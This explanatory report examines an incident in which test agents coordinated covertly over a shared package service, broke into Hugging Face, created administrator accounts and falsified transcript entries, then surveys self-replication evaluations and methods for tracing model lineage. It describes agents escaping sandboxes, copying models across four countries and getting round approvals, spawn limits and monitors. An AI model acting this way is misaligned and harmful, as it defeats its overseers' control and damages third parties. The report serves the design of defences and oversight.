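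About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the roughly 1,300 transcripts, often running it as large nested trees of subagents, because there was too much for three people to read. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in the analysis and that they can't rule out deception.

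### Who started the agents

OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July, after an earlier security problem, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents. They launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents as commercially sensitive. The launch was authorised in the sense that OpenAI chose to make it, but neither report mentions anyone considering whether that many agents was too many.

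Neither report describes an agent starting another agent or copying weights. The reports do not rule out either, because the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed to investigate did not cover them. OpenAI's frontier models can launch a small number of subagents through an official collaboration tool. In this case, agents with separate tasks found each other and collaborated without that tool.

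On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods (groups of programs running together on a cluster) that the agents had created on its systems. A spawn limit that counts only agents would not have covered any of these.

The agents also handed work to one another. The agent that founded the main board met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of notes. The newer agent called the founder its predecessor and became one of the board's main organisers. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

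A lineage record would show these two agents as siblings, both started by OpenAI, but it wouldn't show the handover or the chain of command that followed, because the organiser hadn't created any of the agents it directed. A record of who assigned work to whom would have been more useful here.

Some of the behaviour may have passed between agents through training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases, and that the research model had been trained while agents were using an earlier message board. A generation cap on running agents would not have covered transmission through training, because every agent in the test was new.

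### How investigators told the agents apart

The agents chose their own names, usually based on their tasks, and anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not which of OpenAI's test runs it came from. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

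The package service was little help in telling agents apart because many test environments used the same credential for it until early July. OpenAI removed that credential from new environments on 5 and 6 July, but the minimal permissions agents needed to install packages still allowed them to leave messages.

Wijk and colleagues could trace messages to individual agents because OpenAI had a separate transcript for each agent. They searched the transcripts for the sources of 100 randomly chosen messages, and found the exact action for 93 and a likely source for six more. But this was slow work done after the event, and their whole investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. If the package service had recorded a separate identifier for each agent, responders could probably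 have matched messages to agents much sooner.

### Why OpenAI didn't know until 20 July

| Date | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has gained administrator control of the service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
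| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and contacts Hugging Face |

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents stored their files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials.

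OpenAI says that the importance of the message board wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Better identification would not have helped with the 27 June alert, because the responders knew whose agents they were looking at and decided to let the test continue.

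Hugging Face had more trouble identifying the agents, which used its customers' credentials and sent some requests through a machine rented by another company's customer. Fortune (2026), reporting Hugging Face's findings, refers to "the agent", although about 700 took part. An outsider who sees only stolen credentials can't easily tell one busy agent from hundreds.

Each company therefore had part of the evidence. They were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer and apparently had no reason to discuss its own tests. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed the name of OpenAI's server, so it may not have been able to connect the attack to OpenAI any earlier.

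### Which controls might have helped

The table separates what the investigators concluded from what seems to follow from their evidence.

| Control | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replication permission | None, because OpenAI started the agents | Inference |
| Depth or generation cap | None, because the reports describe no agent creating another | Inference |
| Lineage record | Would lead to OpenAI, but only if the victim could see it | Inference |
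| Population cap | Might have made the attack smaller and slower | Inference, though Wijk and colleagues link the scale of the launch to what the agents achieved |
| Separation between agents | Would have made coordination much harder | Both reports blame unintended communication, and OpenAI is strengthening isolation |
| Verifiable identity on outgoing traffic | Might have led to OpenAI sooner | Inference |

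The case for a population cap rests on what the agents achieved together, though Wijk and colleagues don't propose one. They think the agents on the board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They attribute the board's ambitious projects partly to the tens of thousands of agents launched at once and partly to budgets that let some run for days.

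If there were 20,000 agents, the lowest figure that "tens of thousands" allows, each task had about 22. Agents with the same task formed teams. Limiting each task to one agent at a time would have prevented these teams and kept the population below 900. But OpenAI would then have had to run the attempts one after another, which would have taken far longer, and later agents could still have read notes left by earlier ones.

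It also doesn't take many agents to start a useful message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A cap in the hundreds would have left fewer agents searching for a way in, but they might still have found one.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, which suggests that the number of agents mattered. But the remaining agents downloaded the four private repositories almost a day later, so a much smaller population could still do serious harm.

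A cap would also have to apply to the researchers. In Claude Code or OpenClaw, the harness refuses an agent's request for too many helpers. Here, the software that launched the tests would have had to refuse a researcher's request, and someone else should have been able to decide whether to raise the limit.

Of the available controls, separating agents from each other has the strongest support. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents but gave them a shared service that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, isn't designed to keep users from communicating. OpenAI wiped the service on 6 July, erasing the earlier messages, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave notes on it. They also exchanged some files through outside services. Separating agents therefore requires closing or isolating every place where one agent can write something that another can read, which is much harder than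 giving each its own sandbox.

A smaller incident might have happened even if the agents had been perfectly separated. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and the second then reached the internet. In May, an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential while looking for a missing file. Separation would have kept such discoveries from spreading to hundreds of other agents.

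Attaching an identity to outgoing traffic is the most speculative of the three. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its original controls were supposed to address. If its network had attached a verifiable label to each outgoing request, a site could have seen that requests using several people's credentials all came from OpenAI. The network would have to add the label because an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself.

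But a label would not have reached Hugging Face by every route the agents took. When they worked through somebody else's rented machine, Hugging Face would have seen only that machine's traffic and needed its operator's help to find the label. Agents also gained administrator control of the package service on 13 July, so they could have tampered with a label added there. Still, an ordinary server name helped connect the two investigations on 20 July. Sharing such details promptly, including with companies that have no reason to think they are responsible, would take little effort and might have saved several days.

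### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and now requires high-risk agents to run in more isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services. These changes address separation most directly.

The published plan mentions no cap on the number of agents in a test. The closest measure is a tool, still in development, that would let responders stop tests across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It would stop the agents after something went wrong, but wouldn't limit their number beforehand.

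It also mentions no separate credential for each agent. OpenAI is instead expanding its monitoring of identity systems, networks and the reasoning that models write out as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a new framework, coordination between agents in different runs could be enough on its own to trigger an escalation. This rule would cover what responders saw on 27 June and allowed to continue.

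OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess this claim. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

OpenAI also shut down the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was off, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version. The company also stopped training and using models derived from the research model. OpenAI had to know which models descended from which to do this, and the late discovery suggests that its first list was incomplete.

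## Copies that run on machines nobody authorised

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breakouts and break-ins, such as those in the attack on Hugging Face, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical. Three sets of experiments measure how close models are to making working copies on other machines, and Sourbut helped write the first.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides escape into four stages. A model has to obtain its weights, get them running on another machine, find the money or computing power to continue, and keep its access while staying out of human control. The institute wrote 20 families of tasks for these stages and tested seven leading models on them in a sandbox, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers.

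The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would pass. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a model that can retry unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

Models were good at using cloud companies' websites, renting a suitable machine and sending cryptocurrency. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, which required a matching photograph and identity document for an invented person. Models also struggled to get past realistic defences around model weights and to set up copies that kept running. The institute expected models to do better on the identity check, because better image generators came out after the tests.

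The AI Security Institute claims only that a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate in the wild. A model that passed every task might still fail to combine them. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because some models refused to continue once they noticed they were in a simulation, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started.

### From 6% to 81%

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested several of these steps in one continuous run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web server on another, connected by an isolated network. They prompted the agent to break in, find login details and install a working model with its harness. They counted a run as successful if the newly installed model answered a request.

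Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers, so they could not copy their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model giving the orders | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 100% | 6% |
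| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in nine months. The samples are small, but chance can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% and about 65% to 90%. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 in seven months.

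Opus 4 already took full control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights across. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 runs but seldom got the installed model to answer. The improvement therefore came from setting up software, which system administrators do every day. Companies sell coding agents to do this kind of work, so they are unlikely to train them not to do it.

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. That is right for measuring ability, but it overstates how often a model would succeed in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate was 15% if refusals count as failures. Refusal rates also varied widely between targets. The largest Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third.

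Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented server in Canada. It installed itself on a server in the United States, and successive copies spread to servers in Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. Palisade Research calls such a chain a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

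Each step in that chain took about 54 minutes. If every copy made another in that time without fail, one copy would become about 11,000 in twelve hours. This is an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines. If only 33% of attempts succeeded, as they did for this model in the main test, there would be fewer than 50 copies after twelve hours.

A population of unauthorised copies grows only if each copy averages more than one successor, the threshold Takashita used for subagents. Whether it does depends on how many targets each copy can try before somebody shuts it down. A copy needs at least four targets at a 33% success rate, and at least 17 at the 6% rate that the largest Qwen model achieved on its third target.

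### What the critics say about Palisade's test

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each target had a single, easy flaw, ran no defensive software and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also supplied the target's address.

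They also supplied the goal, so this test, like the one at Fudan, provides little evidence about whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about accidents, but someone could still deliberately prompt a model to copy itself, and Air and colleagues think criminals and state-backed groups both have reasons to do so.

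According to Digi24's *Un studiu a observat cum sistemele IA se pot autoreproduce*, O'Reilly also thinks the result was technically possible months earlier and that Palisade documented it rather than discovered it. Even if that is true, a careful write-up provides a baseline. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers the speed of improvement the main news, and measuring that required running the same test on older models.

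O'Reilly's best-known objection is about file size. The largest Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and he likens sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain.

A model this large only runs on servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), where a large download stands out less than it would on an ordinary office computer because the owners move large model files all the time. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as an engineer would. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. File size should still help a company that knows which of its machines should be downloading models.

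The shortage of suitable machines seems a more serious obstacle. Few servers on the internet have the right processors, and fewer still are also open to attack. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test whether a model could find them.

### Anthropic's television boxes

Smaller models could run on more kinds of machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a model could spread across cheap household devices, which are often badly secured. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, and published the study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October.

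In the first test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including Apple computers and a Google AI chip.

Next they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across all of them. Each box held two of the model's layers and passed its results on. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

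The third experiment tested whether an agent placed on one of eight simulated Android devices, hosted on cloud servers, could spread to the others. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model the researchers tested that completed the whole sequence. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

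Zhou and Freeman call these evaluations simplified. The devices had an open connection that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes the researchers describing the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

GLM-5.2 also never ran on the devices it reached, because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It worked from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from Meta, on each device. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* concludes that no model small enough to fit on the devices can yet complete the process.

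Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, went further and wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He is right that no model copied itself or got past a defence. Zhou and Freeman don't claim otherwise, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as admitting, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

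Saxton then tested a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights. He gave it a list of three devices it could use, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening with one model proves little, but it illustrates how much the smallest models still need to improve.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that a model of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability and may be a poor guide to self-replication skill. In Palisade's test, two leading models released a month apart succeeded 81% and 33% of the time. Matching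 GLM-5.2 would also mean passing only the simplified test.

Speed is also a limit. At the boxes' rate, getting a model running on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, about as many as the Kimwolf network of hijacked devices reached, would take 6,300 years of agents' work, but the new copies would share that work. Two million devices in groups of 15 would run about 133,000 copies, which one copy could reach in about 17 doublings. If each doubling took 71 to 150 hours and nothing went wrong, that would take 50 to 106 days.

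Something would go wrong, and the gain would be small. Zhou and Freeman estimate that all two million devices would provide about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. A copy that needed a lot of computing power would do better to take over a few powerful servers.

### Offspring with different weights

When Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working Qwen model, it created an agent that shared none of its weights. By the definition used so far, the new agent isn't a copy of Claude, though Claude spawned it. The same is true of GLM-5.2 and its Llama models.

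A lineage record should name Claude as the parent, but that entry alone could mislead an investigator. To predict what the new agent might do, the investigator would need to know that it runs on Qwen, and to find others like it, they would have to search for Qwen's weights. The record therefore needs separate entries for the parent and the model. Zhu and Wang's ledger could already hold both, since its manifest lists an agent's choice of model and its registry lists the parent.

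A third entry should cover the instructions. Palisade's copies received the harness as well as the weights, and in the chain across four countries each also received the original prompt. An agent may also copy only its instructions. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an OpenClaw agent consists of about 50 kilobytes of text files, which can move to a new machine and use whatever model is available there. Those files are more than two million times smaller than Qwen's weights, so the transfer would probably go unnoticed. However, such an agent needs either a good enough local model or one supplied by a company, which can refuse to provide it.

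Changing the weights also affects how fast a lineage grows. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but the Qwen model it installed succeeds 19% of the time, so the lineage spreads at Qwen's rate from the second generation unless Opus keeps working.

The Beijing rule would probably miss this case, because Qwen is not a copy of Claude and is less capable. A rule against installing any model on a machine without the owner's consent would cover it, without requiring anyone to compare the two models.

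### What an escaped copy has to obey

A replication permission works only if an agent can't get the means to copy itself until somebody approves. Air and colleagues used Codex as the harness for the largest Qwen model. Codex can request a person's approval before it runs a command, but they turned that off, as any user can. A copy that has its own weights and a harness with approvals off can run commands without anyone's approval, so the permission doesn't restrict it.

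Spawn limits fail for a different reason. Each machine runs its own harness, which starts a new count, so Codex's June default of six open threads would apply only within each copy, and only if the copy took the setting along. The chain through four countries needed only one new copy per machine, so it could have continued indefinitely without any harness reaching its limit. Nobody can see all the copies at once, as enforcing a population cap would require.

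An escaped copy also has no reason to write a lineage record. Investigators would have to reconstruct one from whatever the copy left behind, such as login records on each machine and the forwarded prompt. This worked reasonably well for OpenAI's agents in July because OpenAI had a transcript for each agent. If copies were running on hacked servers in four countries, the transcripts would be on machines with four different owners, and a copy could delete its own transcript.

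The prompt given to each copy could in theory include a generation cap, such as an instruction to stop after three generations, and a model that follows instructions well might obey it. This would be a sensible precaution in an experiment like Palisade's. But a criminal would leave the instruction out, and a model that had escaped against its instructions could hardly be trusted to follow this one. The cap would also do little good here, because exact copies of weights don't drift.

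All four controls can still make an escape less likely while somebody controls the agent. An agent without spare credentials or open network access has fewer means of escape. Once a copy is running elsewhere, none of these controls can force it to do anything, and only people who control something it needs can still limit it.

### Hosts, payments and customers

A copy that rents its computing power needs an account, a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* points out that somebody has to pay the bill. At the prices Air and colleagues give, Qwen3.6-27B needs a processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A thousand copies would cost $1,000 to $2,000 an hour.

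One copy could perhaps earn or beg enough money to keep running, since models in RepliBench persuaded simulated people to give them money. Earning enough for a thousand copies would be much harder to hide, and harder still if businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents.

Identity checks are harder to rely on. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check in 2025, but the check was simple and the models predated the recent improvement in image generation. A human accomplice could also pass the check for the copy. Hosts that check customers properly would at least force a copy to find an accomplice, who could then be prosecuted.

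None of this affects a copy on a stolen machine, because the machine's owner has already passed the identity check and pays the bill. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that works this way. Researchers at the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, among others, built it to run open-weight models on the processors of infected computers and to use the models to work out how to infect more.

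The cloud company can still help, because it can see when a customer's processors are suddenly busy all night. But the customer is better placed to tell whether the server has been hijacked or is running a large job the customer started. The company could alert the customer whenever a new model starts running on a rented processor. This would cost the company little, and customers who had started the model themselves could ignore the alert.

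Internet providers are probably best placed to remove unauthorised copies from household devices. When providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, older malware that hijacked cameras and routers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers were not notified, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

Quarantine could make a large difference if copies spread slowly. Suppose copies doubled every 150 hours and people removed them as fast as they removed Mirai. After two weeks, the population would fall to about 38% of its starting size with quarantine, but grow by about 23% without notification. If copies doubled every 71 hours, the population would more than double in two weeks even with quarantine. A provider would first have to recognise the infection, but 15 devices constantly exchanging data to run one model would produce a lot of unusual traffic.

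### Security of the weights

Keeping a model's weights secret prevents it from copying itself, whatever its other skills. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best replicator in Palisade's test, but it couldn't replicate itself because its weights are secret. This is a much firmer limit than a refusal, because no one can get around it by persuading the model.

Securing closed weights protects against fewer and fewer models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 has cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so nobody needs to steal Opus's weights to get that level of skill. For now, GLM-5.2's size offers some protection, since a model of more than a terabyte needs a large and expensive server. Good security around closed weights therefore delays the spread of the most capable models, seemingly by months rather than years.

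Developers now give replication less importance in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version drops it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. There is a case for this, because a developer that secures its model weights well can release a model that would be good at copying them. But safety then depends on that security, and in Palisade's results the ability to replicate rose fastest just as developers relaxed their policies.

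### Inside the developer's own data centre

An unauthorised copy may be able to run in the same data centre as the original. Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in facilities already built to run powerful models, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. RepliBench's four stages show why copying may be more likely there.

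| Stage | On a rented server | On a hacked server | In the developer's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Easy only for open weights | Easy only for open weights | The weights are already on the network |
| Getting them running | Ordinary installation | A break-in, then installation | The software is already installed |
| Finding resources | Payment and often an identity check | The owner pays | The developer pays |
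| Persisting | Until the money runs out or the host objects | Until the owner notices | Until the developer checks what is running |

No large file has to leave the company either, so the alarm that might detect stolen weights would not go off.

There is some evidence that this is more than a theoretical worry. A METR report on how AI companies use unreleased models internally concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside those companies, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with one of the testers. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure in July. OpenAI's published figures, 22 administrator accounts and six pods, seem smaller, though a few administrator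 accounts can control many machines. Neither figure is evidence that the agents ran extra copies of a model.

An unauthorised copy is easier to make inside a developer's data centre than outside it, but far easier to stop, because the developer owns the machines and can switch them off without going to a foreign court or getting another owner's consent. Permissions and population caps also work there, because software the developer controls assigns every job to its processors and can refuse unapproved ones.

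To catch a copy that gets past this software, the developer would have to compare the jobs running on its processors with a list of approved ones. OpenAI's late discovery of another version of its research model suggests that companies don't yet do this well. The list should be out of the agents' reach, and the count of running models should come from the hardware rather than a record that an agent could edit.

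## Open-weight models and the tracing of descent

A developer can check what is running in its own data centre, but not on the computers of everyone who has downloaded its model. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can make as many copies as they like. The developer cannot prevent this and usually cannot detect it, so the decision to publish is the last replication permission it gives, and it covers every later copy. A licence can forbid some uses, but it only gives the developer grounds to sue after somebody has broken it.

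People who modify an open model often name the original, and when they don't, the original may still be identifiable from the weights.

### What uploaders declare

Each model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a text file that describes it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that an uploader can name the base model in the card and specify one of four relationships to it. A "finetune" is the base model with further training, and an "adapter" is a small set of extra weights used with the base model. A "quantized" model is compressed by storing each number less precisely. A "merge" combines the weights of several models, so its card can name several parents. If the uploader doesn't specify the relationship, the site infers it.

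This creates a public lineage record, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to study 1.86 million models. They downloaded each model's metadata from Hugging Face and linked the model to any base model its uploader had named. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had children of their own. Some models in the dataset were nearly 40 generations deep. A generation cap of five, which the company with the weekly coding agent would have needed, would have ended those lineages early, but nobody is in a position to impose one on these models.

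The researchers then compared the recorded traits of parents and children.

| Trait | What changed from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Different in 15% of about 320,000 links, usually with looser terms |
| Task, such as translation or writing text | Different in 23% of links |
| Languages | Fewer, with a strong drift towards English only |
| Model card | About half as long, and more often generated automatically |

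Publishers keep little control over how descendants of their models are licensed. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement, but when the licence on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became one without that requirement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement.

They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent. If the changes were random, each model should resemble its parent more than its sibling, so the changes must tend in the same direction. But the researchers compared only the text of the models' metadata, not their weights or behaviour. Siblings may look alike partly because their makers used the same software, which filled in the same labels. The finding is good evidence about how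 people document models, but much weaker evidence about whether safety behaviour passes from a model to its fine-tuned versions.

### How much lineage is missing

Laufer and colleagues counted only declared links between models, so they couldn't measure how many were missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a named base model for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, or 29.6%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also puts the share below 30%, and notes that companies and laboratories hold many more models privately. Some of the other 70% have no base model to name because they were trained from scratch.

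A declared parent may also be the wrong one. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about their origin. The rest often named only the root of the family. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of these remaining models named their direct parent, which would be about one in five of all the models. If a model is ten generations below the root but its card names only the root, a generation cap that relied on the card would count the model as first-generation.

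### Testing whether two models are related

When nobody has declared a parent, a tester who has the weights of two models can check whether they share an origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University developed a way to do this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025).

A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains thousands of small calculating units in an arbitrary order. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, so there is no reason for the 500th unit in one model to resemble the 500th in another. Further training alters the units but leaves them in their places. The test uses this fact:

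1. Take the same layer from both models and compare each unit in one with every unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check whether the pairs occupy matching positions, the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce such close agreement.
5. Combine the results from all the layers.

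With five units, chance would put every pair in matching positions once in 120 attempts. With thousands of units, it would practically never happen.

The Stanford researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, and the probability of a chance match was too small for the computer to store. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its ancestor's original training.

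If the test's assumptions about training hold, the tester can choose the false-alarm rate. A cutoff of 1% should flag one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs. The related pairs scored so low that a cutoff of one in a billion would still flag all of them.

A second version of the test works on models with different architectures, but it has no exact guarantee about false alarms. To check it, Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting points. At four stages of training, the test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. A tester using the common 5% cutoff would have wrongly called the models related at the last stage, which is another reason to use a much stricter cutoff. This version can also trace a model made by cutting down a larger one. It identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

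Neither version of the test shows which model came first, and both count two siblings as related, just as they do a parent and child. Release dates may settle the order. The tests also treat a model as independent if its developer trained it from scratch on another model's answers, a process called distillation. Such a model could learn the other model's behavior without inheriting any of its weights.

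### A quicker scan

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that compares a model with a database of 37 well-known base models. In about two minutes, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of sampled weights instead of the full 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. It compares four things: how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, certain small sets of weights that it reads in full, samples from matching positions in the larger sets, and a mathematical summary of each sampled layer that reordering the units does not change. It reports a match only if the combined evidence gives a probability of at least 90%.

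They tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented the parent.

| What somebody did to the base model | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it further | 12 | Right parent every time |
| Merged its descendants | 1 | Right family, but the tool didn't recognise a merge |
| Compressed it to four bits per number | 1 | Right parent ranked first, but no verdict |
| Added layers | 1 | No match |

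Bin Adil and Aamir report 13 correct parents out of 13, a score that leaves out the last two models, which they had excluded in advance. They also report no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Both results are good, but the samples are small. A tool that missed one parent in five would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 13, and one with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would have the same chance of passing all 107 comparisons. Even a 1% rate would matter in practice. If errors were independent, an unrelated model compared with 37 bases would have a 31% chance of at least one false match.

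Compression doesn't always prevent the tool from identifying a model's origin. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed with a different four-bit format scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity to the original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. At that level of compression, however, the tool can't reliably distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

For merges, the tool can sometimes recover the recipe. If a merged model is 60% one parent and 40% another, each of its weights is roughly 0.6 times the first parent's plus 0.4 times the second's. The tool looks for the shares that best fit the samples:

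y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares α add up to one

Here y stands for the merged model's sampled weights and each x for a possible parent's. The maker of Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its parents, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar. The tester has to supply the list of possible parents. In one trial with the true parent left off the list, the tool gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

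### False alarms

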